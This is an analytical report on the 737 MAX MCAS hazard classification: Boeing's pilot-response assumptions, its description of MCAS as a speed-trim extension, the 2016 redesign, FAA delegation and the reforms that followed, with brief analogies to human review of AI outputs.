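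Boeing kept the hazardous class for that condition. Six internal documents on MCAS requirements, dated from July 2015 to June 2018, repeated the result almost unchanged. They listed a typical reaction time of about four seconds and called a reaction slower than ten seconds "catastrophic due to the inability to arrest the airplane overspeed". The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the result, and the former chief project engineer said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff.

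This result shows that severity depended heavily on timing, with a delay of about six seconds separating a hazardous outcome from a catastrophic one. It does not prove that the major class was wrong, because it comes from a tight turn in the operational envelope and from very few pilots. According to the documents, Boeing had not assessed this failure in the normal envelope.

### The case for Boeing

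Boeing had reasons to trust its assumptions. It had used them on all its models, and an engineer who relied on them in 2012 was following official guidance that the regulator accepted. The NTSB directed its recommendations at the FAA because that guidance allowed such assumptions without clearly telling manufacturers how to account for several alerts at once.

The previous Lion Air crew also stopped the movement. After several activations, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and cut power to the stabilizer motor. He switched it back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and left it off. The crew worked through three checklists, including one for a runaway stabilizer, and flew on to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel. Fortune (2018) reported that even the accident crew kept the aircraft under control for about 10 minutes.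 Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told the magazine he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not, and why Lion Air had not repaired the fault.

These are fair points, and the KNKT found that the airline and the pilots had also contributed to the accident. But according to the KNKT, the successful crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, while MCAS kept activating. Their flight shows that a crew could survive the failure, but the major class required crews to handle it reliably, including less able crews. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the KNKT recommended a redesign that would suit "a larger population of flight-rated pilots".

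The guidance does more to show that Boeing acted in good faith than that its result was right. Boeing could still have simulated the stick shaker and followed up on the slow reaction in its own simulator. The joint reviewers also found that Boeing had not followed its own instructions for safe design, because it relied mainly on pilot action before trying other remedies.

### Severity before and after the pilot acts

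Engineers can judge a failure's severity before mitigation, assuming nobody responds, or after mitigation, assuming the crew responds as it should. An MCAS failure was catastrophic before mitigation and, in Boeing's view, major after it.

Both judgements are useful, but a class based only on the second hides how much the pilots have to do. In the invented example used earlier, a sensor wrongly activates a function 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If an uncorrected activation destroys the aircraft, and such losses must stay within 10⁻⁹ per hour, the share of activations that crews fail to correct can be at most:

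10⁻⁹ ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁶) = 1 in 5,000

To show this by experiment with 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer would need about 15,000 surprise trials without a single failure, which is more than any manufacturer could run. If the hazard is classed as major, nobody has to state a figure for the crew's reliability, because the sensor meets the 10⁻⁵ ceiling by itself. Exposure credit at least gives reviewers a number they can question.

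Aviation needs response credit because, if engineers assumed that nobody would respond, they would have to class many ordinary failures as catastrophic. The class definitions already assume a working crew, since they include the extra work a failure gives the pilots. The credit is reasonable under three conditions, none of which the MCAS assessment met: pilots practice the response regularly, the failure is hard to confuse with another, and tests with ordinary crews include everything else that goes wrong at the same time.

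The joint reviewers proposed that the FAA examine every major hazard that depends on crew action and ask whether it could be catastrophic. This amounts to recording the severity before mitigation next to the official class. A reviewer could then see how much of the difference depends on a person, whether that person flies an aircraft or approves an AI model's output. For MCAS, the entry would have shown a drop of two classes that depended on a few seconds of pilot behavior.

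### The NTSB's recommendations and what followed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019.

| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing consider the effect of all possible alerts wherever its 737 MAX assessments assumed an immediate and correct pilot response, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified transport aircraft |
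| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to check their own processes |
| A-19-13 | Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that the guidance allows |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first |
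| A-19-16 | Require such systems on transport aircraft |

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already called for better ways of assessing human error. The study, which the NTSB cites, found that existing methods were not "very satisfactory".

The FAA went furthest on the MAX itself. The changes it required before the aircraft returned to service in 2020 cover much of A-19-10, since they made MCAS far less dependent on a quick response from pilots and added new procedures and training.

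In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress directed the FAA to write rules for other aircraft. The rules must require a manufacturer that significantly changes an existing design to assess the change using realistic pilot response times and to give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. Another section of the act requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their operational evaluations.

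The act also bars the FAA from certifying a new or changed airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic pilot response times, supported by tests, analysis or other technical validation. But this ban takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of pilot response assumptions. The FAA decides which of the review's recommendations are necessary. The section sets no deadline for the regulations, so the FAA could delay the ban by not issuing them.

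The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, reviewed the field in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). Nearly four years after the NTSB's recommendations, it found no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in a functional hazard assessment (FHA). GAMA proposed that industry develop methods for validating these assumptions and for demonstrating realistic response times. The proposal makes sense because manufacturers have the simulators and the data, but it would also let them design the test for the assumptions that lower their own hazard classes.

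The FAA's 2024 guidance on late or missing crew responses partly addresses A-19-14, because Boeing's argument for the major class allowed for neither. It does not provide the tested methods recommended in A-19-13 or the design standards in A-19-15. The NTSB decides when to close each recommendation, and its ratings of the seven as of 2026 are unclear.

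## Calling a new function an extension, and changing it after it was classed

A hazard class can be too low even if nobody misjudges how bad a failure would be. This can happen in two ways, and both happened with MCAS. If engineers describe a new function as part of one the regulator has already approved, they can reuse the old analysis without asking what is different. If they change a function after classing it, the class may no longer fit what the aircraft does.

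### The 2013 meeting

In May 2013, a group of Boeing employees met to decide how to describe MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed their plan from Boeing's records. On 21 May, someone wrote in Boeing's compliance-tracking database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. The same person suggested looking into dropping the name MCAS and treating the function as "revised speed trim". The previous 737 already had a speed trim system, which also moves the stabilizer automatically.

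An employee who emailed the minutes on 7 June wrote that if they "emphasize MCAS is a new function there may be greater certification and training impact". The group therefore planned to keep the name MCAS inside the company, describe the function to everyone else as an addition to speed trim, and make sure a presentation to the European regulator matched. They also put the plan to an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work for the FAA, who agreed to it. According to the minutes, Boeing could then keep the name "while not driving additional work due to training impacts and maintenance manual expansions".

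Training mattered because Boeing had designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 would need no more than "Level B" training, which can be a lecture or computer course and involves no simulator. On 4 May 2013, the chief project engineer had listed this goal among the program's open risks, partly because MCAS had required a change to the autopilot.

The description "addition to speed trim" was accurate in one sense, since MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system, as the committee accepts. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that MCAS used the stabilizer for a new purpose, to change how heavy the control column felt rather than to trim the aircraft. The regulations had never accounted for that use. The description was therefore a poor account of what MCAS did, and a failure condition depends on what a function does.

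### Boeing's reply

In a letter to the House committee on 3 September 2020, a Boeing lawyer wrote that employees had "repeatedly disclosed the existence of MCAS" to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, referring to it by name and expressly calling it new. Boeing also read the 2013 records differently, saying that the team had recommended keeping the name MCAS and that their manager had agreed.

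The committee answered that the letter left out the other half of the recommendation, about how to describe MCAS outside the company. The manager and the authorized representative seem to have accepted that half too. But the committee conceded that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS and had sometimes called it new. It also noted that no senior officials attended the meeting.

Boeing's reply is a good answer to the charge that it hid MCAS, but a weaker one to the charge that the FAA never understood what MCAS could do. The Transportation Department's inspector general, whom the committee quotes, found that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only under limited conditions. The FAA therefore did not make it an area of emphasis.

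The joint reviewers found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that Boeing had spread the information across many documents and disconnected groups. Many of the documents were revisions of ones for the previous 737. The reviewers thought FAA staff who knew the details would probably have asked for an issue paper, which the regulator and manufacturer use to settle an unusual question in writing. They believed the paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. According to the House committee, the FAA and Boeing completed 88 issue papers for the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

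Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new either, partly because a version already flew on the KC-46 military tanker. But the tanker's version took readings from at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. The MAX version had none of these safeguards, so the tanker's record was weak evidence that the MAX version was safe.

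Calling MCAS an extension probably affected who examined its hazard class and how closely. It did not set the class directly, since Boeing listed unintended MCAS activation as a separate failure condition. But the joint reviewers found that Boeing had not identified MCAS as needing to comply with the rule on equipment that flight crews use, and nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with it.

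### Approving a new aircraft as a change to an old one

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. The FAA issued one for the original 737 in 1967, and Boeing got later models approved by amending it. The MAX was the twelfth of these models. When a certificate is amended, the manufacturer doesn't have to prove again that every unchanged part is safe.

Under the changed product rule, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, the parts that change and any areas they affect must meet the latest requirements. The manufacturer can keep to an older requirement in three cases:

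- the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the area in question;
- complying would add little to safety or would be impractical.

In 2012, Boeing gave the FAA a list of 201 changes from the previous model, which briefly mentioned MCAS among the software changes. The FAA decided that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so the latest requirements applied unless Boeing could justify an exception. The House committee noticed that, after the crashes, the FAA's website described the same changes as "minor".

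The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. The problem was that the rule covered only areas that were changed or affected by a change. It excluded the angle-of-attack sensing system because Boeing had not changed the system and MCAS did not affect how it worked. But the sensors did affect MCAS, because a false reading could now move the stabilizer. The reviewers recommended extending the rule to areas "affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

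Boeing also obtained exceptions. Since the 1980s, most new airliners have had a central alerting system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, but the MAX did not have one. In a June 2012 presentation, a Boeing employee warned that full compliance with the newer alerting rule would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk". Boeing planned to argue that compliance was impractical, and the FAA accepted the argument. According to the House committee, some experts believe a central alerting system might have reduced the confusion in the two cockpits.

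### Would a new certificate have made the MAX safer?

After the crashes, the US transportation secretary appointed a Special Committee to review the FAA's certification process. The committee asked a wide range of people whether a new type certificate would have brought more scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and wrote in its January 2020 report that every expert had answered no. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that the committee's five members considered the process effective and warned that radical changes could undermine it.

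A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told a Senate committee in June 2020 that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect". He argued that the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid many safety rules written since 1967, including those on alerts. The House committee wrote more cautiously that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft "may have helped" to reveal the dangers of its new technology.

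The joint reviewers found that the certification process worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address how changes add up, how systems interact and how crews cope. They also found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support newer safety rules, but they did not say that a new certificate would have prevented the crashes. The Special Committee partly agreed with these findings. It wanted more attention to how a changed item interacts with the rest of the aircraft, and to the combined effect of many changes on the crew.

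The Special Committee based its answer on what its interviewees believed, and it is hard to reconcile with the alerting exception. Boeing could not have used the changed product rule to obtain that exception if it had applied for a new certificate. The review for a new certificate would also have covered the sensors. But it would not necessarily have changed the hazard class, because Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models. Boeing's 787 was an entirely new design, and regulators still grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires. The NTSB found flawed assumptions in the 787's safety assessment too.

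### The 2016 expansion

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. According to the House committee, the early version activated only when the angle of attack and g-force were both high, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, the program's leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

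| | Before the redesign | As certified |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | High | High and low |
| Trigger | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to move that far at 0.27 degrees per second | about 2.2 seconds | about 9.3 seconds |

The redesign removed the requirement for high g-force, which may not have looked like a safeguard. Ordinary level flight does not produce high g-force, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone should not have been enough to activate the early version, but it was enough to activate the certified one.

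The redesign also made the outcome depend more on the pilots. If the early version moved the stabilizer at the same rate as the certified one, it would have reached its limit and stopped within the four seconds that Boeing allowed for pilots to respond. The certified version kept moving the stabilizer for another five seconds unless a pilot intervened.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators of MCAS's wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had seen the expanded system in flight tests. But the joint reviewers found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary system safety assessment to describe the expansion.

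At least one FAA decision relied on the old description. About three hours after the program's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which was no longer true. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

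### Did Boeing recheck the class?

Revision C of Boeing's software requirements for MCAS covered only high speeds, and revision D added low speeds. The FAA certified the MAX with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the system safety assessment (SSA) after revision C, and it saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any later revision.

Boeing's reason was that it considered high speed the critical case. This is partly reasonable, because each degree of stabilizer movement has a stronger effect at higher airspeeds. But the redesign allowed about four times as much movement at low speed, and an aircraft speeds up when its nose is pushed down.

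However, the NTSB reports in a footnote that after the March 2016 change, pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a motion simulator, and that the hazard class stayed the same.

The two statements can both be true. Pilots in a simulator can judge how hard a movement is to control, but they do not work out what might cause it or how often it might happen. Boeing could have run the session, kept the hazard class and never written a new failure analysis. The statements would conflict only if Boeing had written one that the joint reviewers missed, which is possible given how little time they had.

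It is less clear what the pilots tested. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests had included movement to the "maximum authority" of MCAS, but Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had never simulated an unwanted activation beyond 0.6 degrees. Both accounts can be true if Boeing ran the tests before the redesign, when 0.6 degrees was the maximum. In that case, the later session cannot have covered the full 2.5 degrees.

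Boeing's internal documents suggest that the check was limited. Six of them repeated the ten-second "catastrophic" result, and the four dated on or after the day of the redesign still described tests only in tight turns. Most likely, some pilots tried the new version and found it manageable, and nobody then analyzed what could trigger it.

### How a worst case hid a more likely one

Boeing did not update its aircraft-wide failure analysis for MCAS because the worst case was already rated catastrophic, the highest hazard class. In that case, one angle-of-attack sensor is lost and the other gives a false reading.

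The flaw in this reasoning is that a class limits how often a failure may happen, and the worst case is often the rarest. In the invented example used earlier, a sensor wrongly reads high 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If sensors are also lost at that rate, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing one while the other reads high in the same hour is:

2 × (5 × 10⁻⁶)² = 5 × 10⁻¹¹

That is well under the 10⁻⁹ ceiling for catastrophic failures. But the one sensor that MCAS relies on reads falsely high 100,000 times as often. On the previous 737, which had no MCAS, a single false reading could set off warnings and make the instruments disagree. On the MAX, it could also make MCAS push the nose down, which could lead to a crash.

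A worst case can represent milder ones only if the manufacturer holds them all to the same standard, and Boeing did not apply the catastrophic standard to the case of one false reading. The joint reviewers also noted that the analysis was an internal document, although the European regulator had already recommended that Boeing submit it for certification.

According to the House committee, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues on 15 June 2016 what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. One of them replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". That may have been the intention, but MCAS read only one sensor, so it had no second reading to check against.

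### Why ten activations counted as one

If pilots fully re-trimmed after each activation, as Boeing assumed they would, every activation would start from the same position, so later activations would be no more dangerous than the first.

The redesign made this assumption more important. Four uncorrected activations would have left the airplane 2.4 degrees out of trim under the old limit, but a single one had about the same effect under the new limit.

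Boeing soon had evidence that re-trimming might not go as planned. On 13 June 2016, a test pilot flying a low-speed maneuver found MCAS countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer who studied the flight data recommended looking into it further, and another asked whether it was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which Boeing's assumption had ruled out.

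At their meeting on 22 June, staff decided to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS would activate. They called this an "easy fix" and saw no need for more flight tests. The change may well have solved the test pilot's problem, since MCAS would no longer interfere in that maneuver. But it gave little protection against a broken sensor like the one on the Lion Air flight, which read about 20 degrees too high.

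### The rules for changed aircraft up to 2026

The basic rule has not changed since the FAA certified the MAX. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026), the rule still applies the latest requirements to a change and the areas the change affects, with exceptions. The FAA set up this advisory committee in April 2024, and its tasks include considering what the 2020 aircraft certification act requires for changed products. When the FAA extended the charter in March 2026, the committee still had to evaluate whether new regulations were needed. The rule therefore does not yet include the joint reviewers' proposal to cover areas that affect a change.

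The committee reported in December 2024 but asked for more time to work on the examples in FAA guidance on classifying design changes. In a July 2026 addendum, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026) recommended updating them. The examples matter because a manufacturer can use them to argue that its own change is small. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had criticized the guidance on when a change needs a new certificate because it concentrated on large structural changes and overlooked software and the role of the crew. If the FAA adopts better examples, they could correct that without a new regulation.

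The FAA's proposed rule *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) deals more directly with functions that change during certification. It would require manufacturers applying for new or amended airliner certificates to give the FAA certain safety-critical information and to keep disclosing it afterwards. This would make it harder to leave the FAA with an outdated description, as happened after the 2016 expansion, but it would not require anyone to redo the hazard assessment.

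On 26 June 2026, the FAA proposed a broader revision of its airliner standards, which it describes as deregulatory. It expects the revision to make certifying new and changed aircraft cheaper and faster while keeping safety at least as high, partly by reducing the need for exemptions and special conditions. The FAA uses special conditions to set requirements for designs that its rules did not foresee, and the joint reviewers recommended considering them whenever a manufacturer uses a flight control surface in a new way, as Boeing did with MCAS. Fewer special conditions could just mean that the standard rules have caught up with current technology.

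## Who decides the class: delegation to the manufacturer

Boeing chose the hazard classes for MCAS and decided how to describe the system to the FAA. Boeing employees also did much of the FAA's work of checking that the aircraft complied with the rules. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and it routinely does so with large manufacturers through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA authorizes the company, and a unit inside the company acts on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays and supervises the unit's members, called authorized representatives, who can, for example, find that a test report shows compliance with a particular regulation.

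Certification therefore involves two jobs that people in the same company can do. The manufacturer must show that its aircraft complies, and someone acting for the FAA must find that it does. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020) wrote that the FAA remains responsible for that finding whether its own staff or the manufacturer's representatives make it.

### Why regulators delegate

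Regulators delegate mainly because their staff and knowledge are limited. No regulator has enough staff to review every system as closely as the FAA later reviewed the corrected MCAS. The people who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, most aviation regulators delegate for this reason. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, adds that Congress has encouraged the FAA to delegate. The practice is more than 50 years old and has grown as aircraft have become more complex. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites FAA data showing that in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

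The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. Before that, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers, who were either company employees or independent consultants, and each had a contact at the agency. Under ODA, an experienced company such as Boeing appoints and manages its own representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing managers and advisers act as intermediaries between these representatives and the FAA's technical experts, partly because the experts were getting too many inquiries.

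A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. This is one person's account, but Boeing's written procedures are consistent with it. The joint reviewers found that representatives had to try to resolve problems inside the company first. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation to Boeing's ODA unit.

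### How a low-risk judgement protects itself

The FAA meant ODA for designs that are well understood, not critical or low in risk, so that its own engineers could concentrate on safety-critical and novel ones. Somebody therefore has to sort the work before anyone checks it, and a mistake in the sorting can hide itself:

1. The manufacturer judges that a function is low-risk, or only a small change to an old one.
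2. The FAA relies on that judgement and delegates the work.
3. Fewer people outside the company see the details.
4. Nobody outside finds a reason to question the original judgement.

This is close to what happened with MCAS. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA relies on manufacturers to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (AIN, 2020) reports that the FAA concentrated on the larger engines, the landing gear changes and the new electronically controlled spoilers, which are panels on top of the wing. Those priorities were sensible for a regulator that had heard MCAS was a modest addition to speed trim. The joint reviewers later examined how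 the new spoilers affected handling and found that they appeared to meet all the related requirements.

It is harder to show that the hazard class itself led the FAA to delegate. The evidence is mostly about how Boeing described MCAS, and the joint reviewers could not tell how anyone had chosen which items to present to the FAA's staff. Other regulators publish criteria for this choice, typically how critical an item is, how new it is and what past experience suggests. A low hazard class would count against presenting an item under the first criterion. The reviewers thought MCAS should have qualified as new because it differed in important ways from the version on the military tanker.

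They recommended that manufacturers point out any functional change as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard class. This is a good idea because a new function would get attention even if someone had classed it too low. But it still depends on the manufacturer admitting that a function has changed. In 2013, a Boeing group agreed to call MCAS an addition to speed trim, and that group had a reason not to emphasize the change.

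The FAA first kept the system safety documents that covered MCAS and later delegated them to Boeing. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, an FAA engineer reviewed the system safety assessment (SSA) and recommended approving Boeing's request to take over the system's oversight. The engineer told the inspector general that he had not known Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, so he based his recommendation on the earlier version.

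The FAA received the summary of the functional hazard assessment (FHA) too late to influence the design, at about the time it authorized official flight tests. Boeing submitted its formal safety assessments of MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, and the FAA certified the aircraft that March. FAA managers told the inspector general that it "isn't unusual" for these documents to arrive near the end of certification. Boeing's timing was therefore not exceptional, but the FAA may often see a hazard class only after a manufacturer has built an aircraft around it.

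### How much the FAA delegated

The inspector general counted how many parts of the MAX certification the FAA had delegated to Boeing at different times.

| Date | Delegated to Boeing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28 of 87 | 32% |
| November 2016 | 79 of 91 | 87% |
| March 2017 | 91 of 91 | 100% |

The House committee gives the first two counts and calls the items tasks or activities. The third comes from The Columbian, which, like the inspector general, calls them certification plans. Even with the delegation shown in the last row, FAA pilots took part in the flight tests, and FAA staff decided how much training the plane's pilots would need.

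A rise like this can have an innocent explanation, since a regulator might keep an item until it has settled the difficult questions and then delegate the routine work to the manufacturer. The counts also give every item equal weight, whether it concerns the flight controls or something trivial. The MCAS documents are more informative than the totals, because the FAA delegated them to Boeing without knowing how the system had changed.

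The joint reviewers reported that the FAA initially delegated the *acceptance* of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out the tests and analyses the manufacturer will use to show compliance. Accepting a plan means agreeing in advance that this evidence will be enough. Finding compliance is a later decision, made by judging the evidence once it exists. The 40 percent covers only plan acceptance at the start of the project, whereas the inspector general's counts cover the handover to Boeing until the end.

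The two sets of figures may overlap, since the inspector general also used the term "certification plans". The difference between 32 and 40 percent in the early figures therefore probably means little. The 40 percent is consistent with the 87 percent but does not belong to the same series. It matters because a company that accepts its own plan decides what will count as proof, including whether a simulator test has to reproduce every warning in the cockpit. The reviewers did not think that the FAA commonly let other manufacturers accept their own plans, although they had not checked all of them.

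### Twenty-four engineers

The joint reviewers counted 45 staff in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people. The inspector general later put the FAA office's staff at 42 and then 47.

There were about 62 Boeing representatives for each engineer in the FAA office that oversaw them. The ratio is a crude measure, since an overseer doesn't need to repeat everyone's work. But the office was also responsible for five families of airliner, with two technical staff assigned to each, and its engineers had to do the certification work the FAA had kept as well as supervise what it had delegated. The House committee cites a 2015 audit in which the inspector general reported that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often found minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than ones that could lead to the loss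 of a critical system.

The joint reviewers wanted the office to have enough experienced engineers that a shortage would not limit which work the FAA could decide to keep for itself. A short-staffed regulator has its own reason to accept a low-risk classification, because it then has less to do. In this case, a low class would have saved work for both the FAA and the manufacturer, although theworry about convenient down-classification is usually about manufacturers.

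### Pressure, and what representatives kept to themselves

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of the respondents, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. In its list of findings, the committee says that the 39 percent "had experienced" undue pressure, a stronger claim than it makes in the body of its report. The figure is best read as the share of respondents who saw a problem, not necessarily the share whom a manager had pressured. Two former leaders of the MAX program told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant issue.

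Other evidence suggests that the problem was real. The FAA's oversight office interviewed Boeing's representatives and made a formal finding about undue pressure that required Boeing to take corrective action. Gates reports that the inspector general documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for a quick finding of compliance without leaving enough time for review. The Senate Commerce Committee later heard from whistleblowers at several manufacturers and concluded that the risk of undue pressure persisted under delegation.

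None of this shows that pressure led to MCAS being classed as major. It is more directly relevant that, according to the House committee, the representatives knew of problems they did not report to the FAA. Several of them knew about the ten-second simulator result. One questioned MCAS's repeated activations in 2016, and Boeing found "No real requirement violation". Another knew in 2017 that the AOA DISAGREE alert did not work on most of the fleet.

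According to the committee, the representatives did not report their concerns to the FAA because no rule specifically required them to. Their job was to decide whether the design complied, and a hazard class helps determine what compliance requires. Because an unwanted activation was classed as major, a design that relied on a single sensor could comply, and there was no violation to report. Even honest, competent representatives under no pressure could therefore have had no formal reason to call the FAA.

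In a February 2016 email, one of the representatives complained more generally that some Boeing groups described their certification plans in great detail while others gave no detail. The representative had no confidence that the FAA understood "what they are accepting (or rejecting)" and called the situation a "crisis in confidence".

More communication would have helped only if the FAA had also shared the information internally. FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, since the change affected tests they took part in, but they did not tell the FAA engineers responsible for the safety assessment or the staff responsible for pilot training. The House committee partly blames the lack of a central FAA authority for the whole project.

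### Was delegation at fault?

The investigators disagree about whether the FAA delegated too much or knew too little about what it was delegating. The joint reviewers took the second view. They wrote that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if FAA engagement and oversight are adequate. They found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on the MAX was adequate.

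The Special Committee was even more favorable to delegation, since it defended the whole certification process, of which delegation is a large part. Over six months, the committee met FAA experts, trade associations, labor organizations, other government agencies, the FAA's Boeing oversight office, and a large panel of Boeing engineers, test pilots and safety specialists (Department of Transportation, 2020). These people knew the process well, but many had also built it or worked within it.

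The House committee, in a report written by its Democratic staff, called the delegation excessive and said it had eroded the FAA's oversight. It also found several cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in favor of Boeing, including on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. These cases are serious, but they are a poor argument for keeping more work inside the FAA, because the experts who were overruled already worked there. The committee also quotes an FAA employee who said in a survey that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety staff answered that survey, so it may overrepresent unhappy employees.

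In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected in writing to the agency's plan to reorganize its certification service. They said the plan would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent and replace early checks with audits months or years later. They thought such audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that expecting a company with a large financial stake to always make the right finding went against human nature.

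The unions had an interest in keeping their members' jobs, and the reorganization cannot have caused the MAX's problems, because the FAA carried it out only in July 2017. But the unions' argument about timing is strong. By the time an audit after certification could have found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, airlines would have been flying the aircraft or about to fly it.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also concluded that Boeing's ODA did not ensure its staff were adequately independent. According to Gates, one of the audit's recommendations was to examine the conflict of interest that arises when the same engineers finalize design details and assess them for the FAA.

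The joint reviewers' position is the most convincing of these, but it depends heavily on what "adequate" means. Two dozen engineers could perhaps have stayed closely engaged with a third of the items on one aircraft, but it is hard to see how they could have done so for nearly all of them while also covering four other airliner families. The amount of delegation may be harmless in principle and still matter a good deal at the FAA's staffing levels at the time.

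### What an outside reviewer would have needed

A defender of delegation can point out that the FAA accepted Boeing's safety analysis. If the FAA reviewed the analysis first, an independent reviewer might have accepted it too.

According to Gates, the assessment that Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. The Columbian reports that Boeing also did not submit the ten-second result or its aircraft-wide failure analysis. The FAA was therefore approving Boeing's conclusion without seeing some of the reasons for it.

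In January 2019, after the first crash, the FAA held a series of meetings with Boeing and analyzed MCAS in detail itself for the first time. Several of its certification engineers said they had not had a full picture of how the system worked until then. The FAA concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS, or its interactions with other systems, from the safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed in March, and they never finalized it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

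Even a reviewer who sees the assumptions may miss their flaws. FAA guidance supported Boeing's assumptions about pilots, so a reviewer who read them would have had official grounds to accept them. On the 787, the FAA recognized that lithium batteries were new to such an aircraft and set nine special conditions for them in 2007. Boeing's safety assessment still failed to consider the most severe effects of a battery fire, and the NTSB found that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the gap.

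A reviewer of the MCAS analysis would probably have done better with the simulator result, in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. That result would have made the four-second assumption much harder to accept. Outside review is therefore most useful when the reviewer receives the assumptions together with any evidence against them. The same applies to reviewing the class that a proposer has given an AI output.

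### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 addresses several of these problems. According to a summary by Senator Maria Cantwell's office, it requires manufacturers to disclose certain safety-critical information about an aircraft to the FAA. The FAA's 2024 proposal would add that duty to the agency's regulations. The act also authorizes $27 million a year for three years for the FAA to recruit and retain engineers, inspectors, human factors specialists and other experts.

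AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* lists the measures against pressure. The FAA can fine supervisors who interfere with members of an ODA unit, and manufacturers' employees get confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection. These measures help representatives who want to report a violation more than those who don't see one.

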